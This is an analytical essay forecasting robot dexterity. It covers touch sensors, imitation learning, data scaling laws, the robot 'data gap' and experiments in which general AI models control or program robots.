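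The history of machine learning supports his argument less than he suggests, though his description of it is largely right. Speech systems commonly cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands, using methods developed for the telephone. Image systems kept neighbouring pixels together and looked for the same patterns everywhere in the picture, a design based on studies of the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models break text into about 50,000 common pieces and turn each piece into a long list of numbers.

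These preparations made learning easier, but their presence in three successes doesn't prove that learning would have failed without them. Later image networks, known as vision transformers, build in much less of this structure and still work very well when they have enough pictures to learn from. Another reader reminded Brooks that sceptics had once expected language models to fail because they had no experience of the things that words refer to. The same reader added that there is no internet full of dexterity data, which may be the more serious difficulty. (Whether companies can collect enough is the subject of the next section.)

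A camera behind a soft pad turns touch into video, which a computer can store and process with networks built for images. Brooks is still right that touch has no equivalent of the telephone or the photograph. Two such pads may respond differently to the same object, so companies would need to agree on a standard before they could easily share recordings. Nobody can play a recording back to a human finger, either. Robots don't need playback, but it would help the people who teach them.

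Brooks himself describes a promising way to record touch. In Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed parallel to their own, about 10 cm away. When the person moves their fingers, the robot's fingers move the same way, and touch sensors in the robot hand record the contact. The person feels the forces at the robot's joints but not the detailed pressure on its skin. Unlike video of a person, this method provides touch recordings from the same kind of hand that will later use them.

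He also thinks that the companies are training robots to learn the wrong thing. A policy usually turns the latest sensor readings directly into an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. The experiments with unexpectedly light and heavy objects support his description of people. But his criticism of robot training is weaker, since Physical Intelligence has already trained a planner that gives instructions to the policy that moves the arms.

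Brooks's prediction is also narrower than the title of his essay. When another reader suggested infrared, ultrasonic and other sensors as substitutes for skin, Brooks replied that he was claiming only that ordinary cameras would not be enough, and was not arguing against any of those sensors. If Figure or Tesla added good touch sensors and then succeeded, robots would be dexterous without contradicting his prediction about video.

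Touch could still decide whether a robot passes the threshold. The robot can fail ten of the hundred tasks and still pass, but ten is not many if outsiders include tasks with buttons, coins, matches, necklace clasps and the insides of bags. Robots will probably get better at some of these through sight and practice, but the rest seem likely to need touch sensors that are sensitive, cover much of the hand and fit on slim enough fingers. This justifies lowering the estimate for general parity slightly, which roughly cancels the small increase from the results in running and balance.

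## Will more data make robots dexterous by then?

More data will almost certainly make robots more dexterous by 2033. Whether it will be enough for 90% success on unfamiliar tasks depends on how fast companies can collect it and how much each extra hour helps. Researchers have measured the benefit of extra data mostly in small experiments, so any forecast has to extrapolate far beyond their results.

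### From a demonstration to a motor command

Most robots that handle objects learn by imitation. A person demonstrates a task many times, often by teleoperating the robot, and a neural network learns to produce the action the person took in each situation.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated robot arm this way to push a peg into a hole (with a scripted program as the demonstrator instead of a person). Each moment of a recording holds an observation and an action. The observation consists of two small images with depth, one from a fixed camera and one from the wrist, plus the positions of the arm's joints and gripper. The action is seven numbers: how far to move the gripper in three directions, how far to turn it about three axes, and whether to open or close it. In its simplest form, training adjusts the network's settings $\theta$ to minimise

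$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert \pi_\theta(o_i)-a_i\right\rVert^2$$

where $o_i$ is the $i$-th observation, $a_i$ is the recorded action and $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the action the network would have taken.

This simple form fails when there are several good ways to do something. If half the demonstrators reach around the left of a mug and half around the right, the average of their actions goes straight into the mug. Xu and colleagues therefore used a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them over 100 steps into one plausible action. Such a policy can go left or right without averaging the two.

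A vision-language-action model does the same job but starts from a network that has already learned from images and text. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one. The image-and-text network turns a camera image and an instruction, such as "Unscrew the cap from the bottle", into a long list of numbers. A second network uses that list and the robot's joint positions to refine random numbers into a short sequence of movements. Small adapters convert between the shared network and the joints of each type of robot. The robot's controller then drives the motors to make those movements.

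More of the same data may not fix a weakness of learning by imitation. A small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, where its next action is likely to be worse. Hu, Wu and colleagues note in *RaC* (2025) that even with more than 5,000 demonstrations, the best specialised models hung up a T-shirt only about 75% of the time. They attribute this to demonstrators mostly recording clean successes. In DROID, a large public collection, they found that only 3.68% of episodes included a recovery from a mistake.

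One remedy is to let the robot try and have a person take over when it is about to fail. The person first moves the robot back to a familiar position and then finishes the step. Robots trained on recordings of these corrections learned to back up and try again, and they did better than robots trained with earlier methods, with a tenth of the data collection time.

### Where the data comes from

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) points out that robots have no such archive, because a record of what a robot saw and did, and what happened next, does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. Developers have to collect these records deliberately or use a substitute that lacks some of that information.

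| Source | What an hour of data costs | What it fails to record |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | An hour of an operator's time and a robot's | What a hand would have felt; usually, recovery from mistakes |
| Hand-held or wearable grippers | An hour of a person's time and a simple device | The robot's own arm; separate movements of the fingers |
| First-person video | Very little, if the person is working anyway | Forces; exact finger positions, without special equipment |
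| Simulation | Computation, and the work of building scenes | How real cloth, liquids and friction behave |
| Robots at work | Little beyond the cost of running the robot | Jobs that robots cannot do yet |

Teleoperation data matches the robot best but is hard to expand. Sartor and Thompson (2024) observe in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* that it grows only in proportion to the human time spent collecting it, and can never exceed 24 hours a day per robot. Public collections are correspondingly small. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) combined 23 of them, some simulated, in *RoboJEPA* and got 6,692 hours of recorded actions, or about nine months. The 2.9 million episodes last eight seconds on average, so few can show a task as long as making a bed.

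A person does the chore directly with a hand-held gripper, and the recording shows how a robot with the same gripper would have to move. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi used about 20,000 hours of such data for the experiments in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), and has more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings in all, about 15 times the public total.

Head-mounted cameras are even easier to hand out, since people can wear them during ordinary work. But according to *EgoDex* (2025), ordinary video doesn't show finger movements precisely enough. Its team used headsets that track every finger joint to record 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, but the recordings contain no touch data.

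Simulation can produce as much data as the available computing power allows. It worked very well for running and drone racing, but less well for tasks with a lot of contact. Robots at work may eventually become the best source, because a robot whose work covers its cost can record data at almost no extra cost. But it can't record jobs it isn't yet good enough to do, and a thousand laundry robots would mostly add more data about laundry.

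### Diminishing returns

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as data, model size or computation grows. For data, the usual form is

$$\text{error} = a \times N^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the amount of data, $a$ sets the starting level and $b$ sets how quickly the error falls. To cut failures tenfold, $N$ has to grow by a factor of $10^{1/b}$. If $b$ is 0.5, this takes 100 times the data. If $b$ is 0.2, it takes 100,000 times. Suppose a robot fails half the time after training on 1,000 hours. To fail only 5% of the time, it would need 100,000 hours in the first case and 100 million in the second. A company could plausibly collect 100,000 hours in a few months, but 100 million is far more than anyone has.

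Sartor and Thompson searched 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data and fitted 131 curves to the failure rates. The average exponent was 0.276 and the median 0.217. The average was 0.389 for tasks in the training data but only 0.155 for unfamiliar tasks, so halving the failures on unfamiliar tasks takes almost 90 times as much data.

These exponents are less reliable than they look. In a typical experiment, the largest dataset was only ten times the size of the smallest. Many experiments had only three data points. The fitted formula has three adjustable numbers, including a minimum error that no amount of data removes, so it can fit most sets of three points exactly. Sartor and Thompson also restricted the analysis to exponents between 0 and 1, which covered 87% of the experiments but excluded any in which more data made the robot worse.

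They conclude that robots gain more from scaling than language models do, which would be very encouraging. But the exponents for language describe how fast errors in predicting text fall, while those for robots describe how fast task failures fall, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports more hopeful results from adding places and objects to the training data. The researchers tested robots on places and objects that were not in that data. Sartor and Thompson quote exponents between 0.446 and 0.844 for this work, which means that a tenfold cut in error takes between 15 and 175 times as many places or objects. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. When both the place and the object varied, a quarter of the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them.

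So folding one shirt in each of a thousand bedrooms should teach a robot much more than folding a thousand shirts in one bedroom. This probably helps explain why the average exponent for unfamiliar tasks is so low, since many experiments added demonstrations without adding much variety. However, each robot in the 2024 work learned a single task, so the results apply to a known task in a new place and provide little evidence of how many tasks a robot must learn before it can do a new one.

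Variety also helps little with a tight fit. When Xu and colleagues narrowed the gap between the peg and the hole from 10 mm to 4 mm and kept the task otherwise the same, the exponent fell from 0.72 to 0.19. For stacking thin blocks on the narrowest base, it was 0.06. At that rate, a tenfold cut in failures would take about 50 quadrillion times the data.

| Experiments | Exponent $b$ | Growth needed for a tenfold cut in error |
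|---|---|---|
| Sartor and Thompson, familiar tasks | 0.389 | 370 times the demonstrations |
| Sartor and Thompson, all tasks | 0.276 | 4,200 times |
| Sartor and Thompson, unfamiliar tasks | 0.155 | 2.8 million times |
| *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* | 0.446 to 0.844 | 15 to 175 times the places or objects |
| Xu and colleagues, 10 mm gap | 0.72 | 24 times the demonstrations |
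| Xu and colleagues, 4 mm gap | 0.19 | 180,000 times |

Xu and colleagues also fitted a formula for the number of demonstrations $N$ that a robot needs to reach a given success rate when the gap is $P$ millimetres:

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P-c} + n$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants, and $c$ is the tightest gap the whole system can handle. As $P$ approaches $c$, the number of demonstrations grows without limit.

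For the peg, $c$ was 2.35 mm. Removing the wrist camera raised it to 3.85 mm. Switching to quicker, more direct demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 mm, even though the program that produced them failed half the time and the team had to discard those attempts. Engineers can therefore lower this limit with better sensors and more direct demonstrations, even when more recordings of the old kind would help very little.

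These results all came from simulation, using plain imitation learning and one training run per data point. The limit doesn't apply to every robot, since Physical Intelligence's robot has turned a key in a real lock, which leaves much less than 2 mm of clearance. But the results are a good reason to doubt that the data used to teach robots to tidy rooms will also teach them to thread needles.

### Twenty thousand hours of people's hands

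Zheng and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker Nvidia, tested how far first-person video can replace scarce robot data. They collected 20,854 hours of video covering 6,015 tasks in homes, shops, workshops and factories. Software estimated the position of 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. The full method then adds about 50 hours of recordings of people and four hours of recordings of robots doing similar tasks in front of matching cameras. Finally, it adds up to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task.

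The tests were hard by the standards of robotics. The robot had to roll up a shirt, take one card from a deck, pick up fruit with tongs, unscrew a bottle and move liquid between two tubes with a syringe. To measure the effect of the video alone, the team skipped the middle stage and trained versions on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video. The average score rose from 0.30 to 0.71.

The scoring gives partial credit, so this score does not mean the robot succeeded 71% of the time. A robot that grasps the tongs and then does nothing useful gets 0.4. The improvement is still large, and error on held-out video fell very steadily as the amount of training video grew.

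The amount of video needed to reach a score of 0.9 depends on how the trend continues. If the score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in video, it would take about 80,000 hours. If the shortfall from a perfect score instead follows a power law through the same two endpoints, it would take about 750,000 hours. The first assumption can't hold forever, since it eventually predicts scores above 1, but it might hold until the score reaches 0.9. Zheng and colleagues don't extrapolate beyond their data. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) leaves open how much of the gain depended on using a robot hand so similar to a human one.

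Later experiments have given less consistent results. In *HumanScale* (2026), errors in predicted actions kept falling as first-person video grew from 100 to 5,000 hours. But Xu and colleagues found that lower error of this kind doesn't always mean more success at the task, although it did in Zheng and colleagues' study. In *UniWAM* (2026), adding human video to robot data began to help only once the training data reached 1,000 hours.

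*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports one simulated test in which success rose from 71.2% with 100 hours of video to 80.0% with 10,000. Without video, it was 69.5%. If success kept rising by 4.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in video, reaching 90% would take almost two million hours. With a different version of the model, success on the standard test stayed between 87.4% and 89.0% from 100 to 50,000 hours, though it still rose with more video in tests under changed conditions.

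Perhaps the most useful of these results comes from real robots in *LAPT-Scale* (2026). The team held the robot data fixed and trained on up to 5,000 hours of human video, with several ways of labelling what the people were doing. Three tasks with 20 attempts each gave these average success rates:

| Labels on the video | No video | 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated hand motion | 55% | 58% | 75% | 55% |
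| The team's own learned action codes | 55% | 63% | 80% | 85% |

The same 5,000 hours of video added either nothing or 30 points, depending on the labels. Some of this difference is noise. With hand-motion labels, success at one cup task rose from 50% to 100% and then fell to 40% as the amount of video increased. Even so, better labelling probably mattered at least as much as another few thousand hours of video.

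### Half a million hours at one company

Generalist AI, a robotics company, has made the boldest claims about scale. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes how the company collects data with "data hands", wearable pincers that record video and small movements while people do manual tasks. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* presented a model meant to show that robots, like language models, improve predictably with more data and computation. GEN-0 was reportedly trained on about 270,000 hours of data. Five months later, the company's *GEN-1* announced a successor trained from scratch on half a million hours.

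According to the company's figures in Robotics and Automation News (2026), GEN-1 succeeds 99% of the time on certain tasks, compared with about 64% for its predecessor, and works up to three times faster. It needs only about one hour of robot data to learn each new task. If an hour is enough for a wide range of jobs, a small business could afford to adapt a robot to a new task and do it in an afternoon.

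The jump from 64% to 99% is rather weak evidence for a scaling law, though. Failures fell from 36% to 1% while the amount of data didn't quite double. If data alone had done this, the exponent $b$ would be almost 6, far higher than any in the table above. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, and The Robot Report says that Generalist also improved its algorithms.

Generalist chose the tasks and reported its own results, and no outside laboratory seems to have repeated the tests. The company claims only "mastery of simple physical tasks", writes that GEN-1 "does not solve all tasks", and accepts that some jobs need a success rate of more than 99%.

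Generalist AI's newer model is more relevant to general parity. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 83% on short, simple tasks after brief training on five minutes of data for each. With only a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and no additional training, the rate was 59%. Learning anything from so short a demonstration is impressive, but at 59% a step, a robot that couldn't repair its mistakes would finish a five-step chore only about 7% of the time.

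### Room for larger models

Robot developers could use far more computation than they do. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest manipulation models had used about 1% as much as frontier AI models in other fields. That figure includes earlier training on text and images, so the share for robot training alone is even smaller. The most that Epoch AI found for robot training alone was about $10^{23}$ operations. The language model Grok 4 took about $5 \times 10^{26}$, or 5,000 times as many.

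Several laboratories that build manipulation models also build much larger models of other kinds, so they presumably have the computing power to train larger manipulation models. Epoch AI suspects that a shortage of robot data, and perhaps limits in the hardware, keeps them from using that power well. If those constraints eased, developers could quickly scale up a hundredfold without waiting for new data centres.

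A hundredfold increase might help less than its size suggests. Sartor and Thompson found only one paper that measured how computation affects robots' success rates, and its curves gave an average exponent of 0.141. With that exponent, 100 times the computation would cut failures roughly in half. The 44% failure rate of Figure's robots would fall to about 23%, still more than twice what the threshold for approaching general parity allows.

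Epoch AI's comparison predates some much larger robot models. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes one with 552 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. With only five demonstrations per task, it succeeded 77.4% of the time on one simulated test, versus 39.4% for a two-billion-parameter version. The gap generally narrowed as demonstrations increased, so a large pretrained model seems to make up for some of the missing robot data. But at two bytes per parameter, the model needs about 1.1 terabytes of memory, which is hard to fit into a robot. It would probably have to run on a computer elsewhere, which would delay the robot's responses.

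Some abilities may also require a model of a certain minimum size. Zholus and colleagues trained world models, which predict what a robot's cameras will see after a given action, and let robots choose actions by comparing the predictions. Only models with at least two billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object. With smaller models, the gripper often opened and dropped the object. By contrast, in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, increasing the model from two to ten billion parameters helped less than increasing the amount of data.

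### The 100,000-year data gap

The roboticist Ken Goldberg has called the difference between the data available to robots and to language models a "100,000-year data gap". Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would take 100,000 years, or about 876 million hours, to read about 13 trillion words, and language models learn from trillions of words.

Suppose the largest collection of robot data held 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, in late 2025. To reach 100,000 years, it would have to grow more than 3,000-fold. It would get there around 2029 if it grew tenfold every year, or around 2033 if it grew threefold every year.

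Updating the starting figure to GEN-1's half a million hours (57 years) in April 2026 hardly changes either date. The earlier starting figure and GEN-1's imply that data is growing by a factor of about 4.4 a year, which would close the gap in 2031.

Two figures five months apart are a poor basis for a trend, and steady exponential growth is a strong assumption. If Generalist kept adding 46,000 hours a month, closing the gap would take about 1,600 years. If its dataset tripled every year instead, it would have to collect nearly 600 million hours in the final year. That would take almost 300,000 people working full-time and cost about $15 billion at $25 an hour. A very large technology company could pay that, and the cost would be much lower if people wore cameras while doing jobs they were already paid for. But a company would have to be quite confident in the scaling law before it spent the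 money.

Hours of text and hours of robot data may not be comparable. An hour of towel folding contains far more raw numbers than an hour of reading, but much less variety. Nie and colleagues add that physical conditions multiply. Ten kinds of lighting, ten tables and ten ways of holding a cup make a thousand combinations, and practising each condition separately doesn't cover them all. If so, the real gap could be even wider than Goldberg's number.

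There are also good reasons to think it is narrower. A vision-language-action model has already learned from text and images what a towel is and where people keep them, so its robot data only has to teach it how to move. Children also learn from far less data. A five-year-old who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 22,000 hours of experience, close to the amount of video in *EgoScale*, and can already dress and use a spoon. Children have touch, choose what to try next, and have brains that evolution has prepared for the job, but they show that learning to handle objects doesn't inherently take 876 million hours.

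Closing the data gap would not guarantee dexterity either. Going from half a million hours to 876 million is a roughly 1,750-fold increase, which would cut Figure's 44% failure rate to 10% if the scaling exponent were about 0.2. With Sartor and Thompson's average exponent of 0.276, failures would fall below 6%, but with their average for unfamiliar tasks they would still be about 14%. This calculation is very rough because it combines one company's robots with another's data and extends curves that typically cover a tenfold range to more than a thousandfold.

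Data could bring robots to about 90% success on practised chores by 2033 if collection keeps growing at least threefold a year. General parity with humans also requires success on tasks the robot has never practised, which start from a higher failure rate and probably improve more slowly. Better methods may help more than extra hours of training data, since recovery training, clearer demonstrations and better labels have each greatly improved results from the same amount. These gains could add to those from data growth, so it seems reasonable to raise the estimated chance of general parity from one in five to about one in four.

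## Could general AI models speed up robotics?

The scaling laws for robot data rest on the assumption that robots will keep learning as they do now, mostly from recordings of physical work. General AI models, the kind that people use for writing and programming, could invalidate that assumption. A general model could command the robot directly, write or train the policy that controls it, or speed up robotics research as a whole by doing much of the engineers' work.

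Until recently, general AI models showed little promise at controlling robots directly. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., July 2026) tested general models on 40 simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models had to choose every arm movement themselves, the best completed 5.5% of attempts and many completed none. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did far better on a different set of tasks.

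### A language model at the controls

RoboDojo is a benchmark of 42 simulated tabletop tasks, with a public leaderboard of robot policies. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra 50 times on each task. It succeeded in 22.5% of trials, compared with 19.3% for the best of the 40 policies on the leaderboard. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.9% with the same software around it, so the ability came from the model.

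Astra's results were uneven. It solved 40% of tasks that involved laying out the answer to an equation, while no policy on the leaderboard solved any. But it never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which the best policy did 59% of the time, and it built a tower of blocks in only 2% of trials, compared with 79% for the best policy. Zhang and colleagues also gave the general models a written description of each task and its scoring that the policies did not get, so the narrow overall lead is not very meaningful. They also tried Astra on physical robots, but stopped after it repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment.

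*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from physical robots. The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Most of the team work at Robocurve, a start-up that evaluates robots and AI models, so they benefit if people think this subject is important.

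Researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a two-armed robot with three cameras. Some models ran at several settings for reasoning effort or speed, which made 15 configurations. Each configuration attempted each of six RoboDojo tasks 20 times, for 1,800 trials in all. The tasks were to stack bowls, put three objects in a safe and shut it, sort objects, cap a pen, pack and pour fruit, and stand bottles upright.

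At each turn the model received the instruction, the camera images and the positions of the arms. It replied with seven numbers for each arm: three for where the gripper should go, three for its orientation and one for how far to open it. Ordinary geometry software worked out the joint angles, and simple checks limited how far an arm could move at once. The model then received the result and gave its next action, up to a maximum of 40 actions.

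The robot earned 25% for each of the three objects it put in the safe and the last 25% for closing the lid with all three inside. Each trial's score was the highest the robot reached, even if it later undid the work.

The best configurations averaged between 45% and 48%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 48.4%, 0.13 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These averages mostly reflect partly finished tasks, although the five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials, compared with at most 25% for the four weaker ones.

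Much of the difference was in grasping. Two of the weaker models closed the gripper on nothing about 60% of the time, compared with 32–39% for three of the stronger ones. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether or not it held a bowl. The stronger models checked by lifting, while weaker ones often let go of a bowl they were already holding and tried again. A fingertip would have felt the rim at once. Reasoning partly made up for the missing sense of touch, but required an extra action.

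Leet and colleagues then fitted a trend to the models that set a new record at release. Between July and October 2026, the best score doubled every 53.9 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. Leaving out one record at a time gave doubling times between 44.3 and 61.1 days.

### Testing the doubling time

The score can't exceed 100%, so from 48.4% it can double only about once more. If the trend continued, it would reach 100% in late November 2026 and an impossible 150% a month later.

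A more sensible scale for a capped score is the log-odds:

$$L = \ln\frac{S}{1-S}$$

Here $S$ is the score as a fraction. On this scale, going from 50% to 90% is as large a step as going from 90% to almost 99%, so the score rises more slowly as it nears the cap. The published trend implies a score of about 16% in early July. If the log-odds keep rising at their average rate between that score and 48.4% at the start of October, the odds will double about every 37 days.

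| Mean score | If the score keeps doubling | If the log-odds keep rising steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Early November 2026 | Early December 2026 |
| 90% | Mid-November 2026 | End of January 2027 |
| 99% | Late November 2026 | Early June 2027 |
| 150% | Late December 2026 | Never |

Changing the scale delays reaching 90% by only about ten weeks, so the cap is not a strong reason for pessimism. The mix of tasks in the score is a bigger problem. In the 180 trials of the bottle task by each model's best configuration, the robot stood one bottle up six times and never stood up two. If that task stayed near zero, perfect results on the other five would give an average of 83%, and the models would never reach 90%. The setup partly explains the failures, since the bottles were nearly out of the arms' reach and the software limited how far the grippers could tilt. A person using the same arms might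 also have struggled.

The record also covers less than four months and may exaggerate progress. Leet and colleagues tested Astra in four configurations and Opus 5.5 in three, but each older model in only one, and the best of several configurations tends to score higher than a single one. Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% at high reasoning effort and 48.3% at extra-high effort, a setting at which none of the older models ran. The fit also depends heavily on Argon's tiny lead. When the team resampled the trials, Argon set a record in 45% of the samples. Doubling times were around 53 days in those samples and around 42 days in the rest.

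An instance of Astra graded every trial, including Astra's own, from the camera footage. This is probably a smaller problem than it sounds. Astra didn't rank itself first, and *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compared its verdicts on 400 single robot actions with people's. They agreed on 79% of outcomes at first, and on more than 90% after the people reconsidered the disagreements in light of Astra's answers. Judging whether a bowl sits inside another bowl should be easier than judging single movements.

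No later study seems to have repeated the six tasks with newer models, so the trend remains untested. Research published in November mostly examined Astra more closely. Du and colleagues analysed its actions on 12 benchmarks and found that it almost never went for the wrong object. It usually failed because the gripper closed slightly too high, too low or to one side. It eventually repaired 58% of its failed actions, an advantage over policies that only imitate people, but it repaired only a third of those in which the final alignment was wrong. *VICTR* (2026), which gave Astra five attempts per task in a pilot test, also concludes that it plans well and that robot-specific policies are still better at the physical part.

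The trend is good evidence that general models are quickly getting better at simple handling. It provides very little evidence about when they will meet a threshold of 100 unfamiliar tasks, because it can't measure progress beyond six easy ones.

### Minutes and dollars

General models do much better without the severe limit of 40 actions. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave Astra up to two hours per trial, a depth camera and the freedom to write programs as it worked. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task configurations on physical robots. The tasks included assembling parts, turning dice to a chosen number and throwing an object at a target. Astra folded a towel in all five trials when it could make the folds one after another, and in three of five when both arms had to fold at once.

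The towel task took 51 minutes and cost $24 on average. In one 49-minute assembly run, the model spent 68% of the time reasoning, and the robot moved for less than a quarter of it. Jia and colleagues also tried a version that grouped several movements together and reused measurements. It cut the time to assemble eight parts from 37 minutes to under eight minutes and the cost from about $17 to $4, and it succeeded in all five trials. The model itself was unchanged, which suggests that better software around it can avoid much of the delay.

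The fastest configuration in Leet and colleagues' tests completed a subtask, such as placing one object in the safe, every 66 seconds. If a person takes five seconds, that is about 13 times as long, and the threshold is twice as long. Each subtask cost $4.51, while five seconds of a person's time costs about 3.5 cents at $25 an hour. The cheapest model cost $0.38 per subtask but took over four minutes. The best speed had risen 4.4-fold in eight weeks and the lowest cost had fallen 6.2-fold, so neither gap looks permanent. But part of the gain in speed came from paying for a faster service. At ordinary speed, Astra completed about 32 subtasks an hour instead of 54, for $1.67 each.

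Waiting for the model does little harm when a robot arm can hold still, though Argon was so slow that an arm sometimes overheated while holding itself up. But a robot that has to keep its balance would fall while it waited. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that 30 seconds of humanoid movement took 250 calls to the model, at about 40 seconds each, so the simulation had to be paused for a total of two and three-quarter hours. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested produced one every few seconds.

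General AI models would have difficulty with timing even if they could answer instantly. *Embo-Harness* (2026) found that these models planned movements of similar size whether the robot had a short or a long time to carry them out. Such a model can place a bowl but would probably spill a full glass.

However, a general model could plan the robot's actions while a fast policy controls balance and fine motion.

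### Writing and training the policy

Berman and colleagues compared these divisions of labour. Several of the general models wrote programs that kept a four-legged robot balanced, but most could do little when they commanded the motors directly. On simple control problems, nearly all of them did worse when they had to train a policy by reinforcement learning than when they wrote a program. Training has more steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result.

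General models succeeded at the kitchen tasks far more often when they supervised an existing policy than when they controlled the robot directly. But every model still did worse than the policy on its own, because the models overruled it too often. The strongest models did help on three new tasks that the policy could never complete. This pattern is encouraging for general parity, which depends on unfamiliar tasks, though three tasks are very few.

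Robot programs written in advance have a serious weakness because they can't adjust when something unexpected happens, such as a tube falling over in an unforeseen way. Jia and colleagues had Astra write and refine programs in simulation with a method called ASPIRE, then froze them. The frozen programs succeeded in 70 of 75 simulated trials but only 3 of 25 physical trials, even though ASPIRE had also allowed some refinement on the robot. When Astra controlled the robot throughout, it succeeded in 23 of 25 physical trials.

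A general model can also generate training data for other models. Jia and colleagues collected 5,658 successful simulated runs by Astra and trained a much smaller open model, Qwen3.6, on them. Qwen3.6's success rate on one simulated benchmark rose from under 1% to 57.5%, compared with 70.6% for Astra. The training and test tasks did not overlap. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), a general model operates a physical arm to produce new demonstrations, which otherwise takes a human operator's time.

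This could ease the shortage of robot data. A robot that practises overnight under a general model's control would record mistakes and corrections, which human demonstrations mostly lack. But the general model's weaknesses would limit the data. If Astra never succeeds at inserting tubes, it can't provide many good examples, so a model trained on its data would have to learn that task by trial and error or from people.

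### Could automated research leapfrog the data problem?

On 17 August 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress*, which argues that scaling laws for robots might underestimate future progress because better general models could remove the need for more robot data.

ameliakmichael's essay *how frontier ai models could leapfrog* starts from the observation that robotics has so far gained little from each new general model. Robot policies already contain a model of images and text, but a small one is enough to recognise a towel. Physical Intelligence's π0, for example, used one with three billion parameters. A more capable model would not make the robot better at recognising or folding the towel.

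But a general model above some level of ability might build simulations realistic enough to train robots for delicate contact. It might infer the forces and finger movements missing from existing video, or invent a better training method. None of these would necessarily require much new physical data. A laboratory could then improve its robots suddenly after a new general model is released, and a curve fitted to the performance of earlier robots would not predict the improvement.

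The essay also suggested that general models might come to control robots themselves. Astra appeared less than three weeks later and partly confirmed this. Its result on RoboDojo is a fair example of a jump that the scaling laws would not have predicted, since it did not come from collecting more demonstrations of those tasks.

The argument about simulation is weaker. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* suggests that large simulated worlds would more plausibly help with planning and coarse movement than with fine motor control. ASPIRE's 3 successes in 25 support this view, because the programs Astra had written worked almost perfectly in simulation. A more capable model might build a better simulator, but it would still need measurements of how real cloth and rubber behave. If no camera or sensor recorded a force, the model could only guess it from what happened next. The essay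 concedes that robots may need more physical data and that coding agents had not yet dramatically sped up robotics.

General AI models have sped up parts of robotics. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated an August 2025 experiment in which two teams of Anthropic staff without robotics expertise programmed a robot dog, one with AI help and one without. On the four tasks both teams finished, the team with AI help took 181 minutes and the other took 361. In the repeat, Claude Opus 4.7 did the same tasks in under ten minutes without human assistance. The tasks were mostly software, such as connecting to the camera and detecting a beach ball. When the dog had to nudge the ball back to its starting point, the model's program failed.

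That split matters for research as a whole. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the time in a research project goes on physical work, and AI makes the rest $k$ times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/k}$$

If physical work takes half of a project's time and the rest becomes 20 times faster, the whole project goes 1.9 times as fast. If physical work takes a fifth of the time, the project goes about 4.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast programming could not raise these figures above 2 and 5. Nobody has measured the physical share, $f$, for robotics, and it isn't fixed. A rich company could run a thousand robots side by side, and AI could choose more informative experiments. But people still have to reset most physical tests, and a touch pad that should last for a million grips takes time to wear out.

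How much AI could speed up robotics by the end of 2033 also depends on when it starts to help. If AI began doing most of the non-physical research at the end of 2030, near the Metaculus median for general AI, three years would remain. At 1.9 times the usual speed, researchers would make about 5.7 years' worth of progress in that time. That could easily be enough if robots would otherwise have approached human-level performance shortly after 2033, but not if they would otherwise have taken decades longer.

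Manufacturing is a separate limit. AI can design a better robot hand in a day, but making the moulds, motors and test units takes months, and building enough robots to affect the job market takes much longer. This mainly delays parity in paid work. Better control software can reach existing machines quickly, although it can't give a two-finger gripper a sense of touch. Isola (2026) points out in *Robot-Use Agents* that a general model running in a data centre could operate any internet-connected robot without new motors or sensors, but warns that it may be slower and less reliable than a dedicated system.

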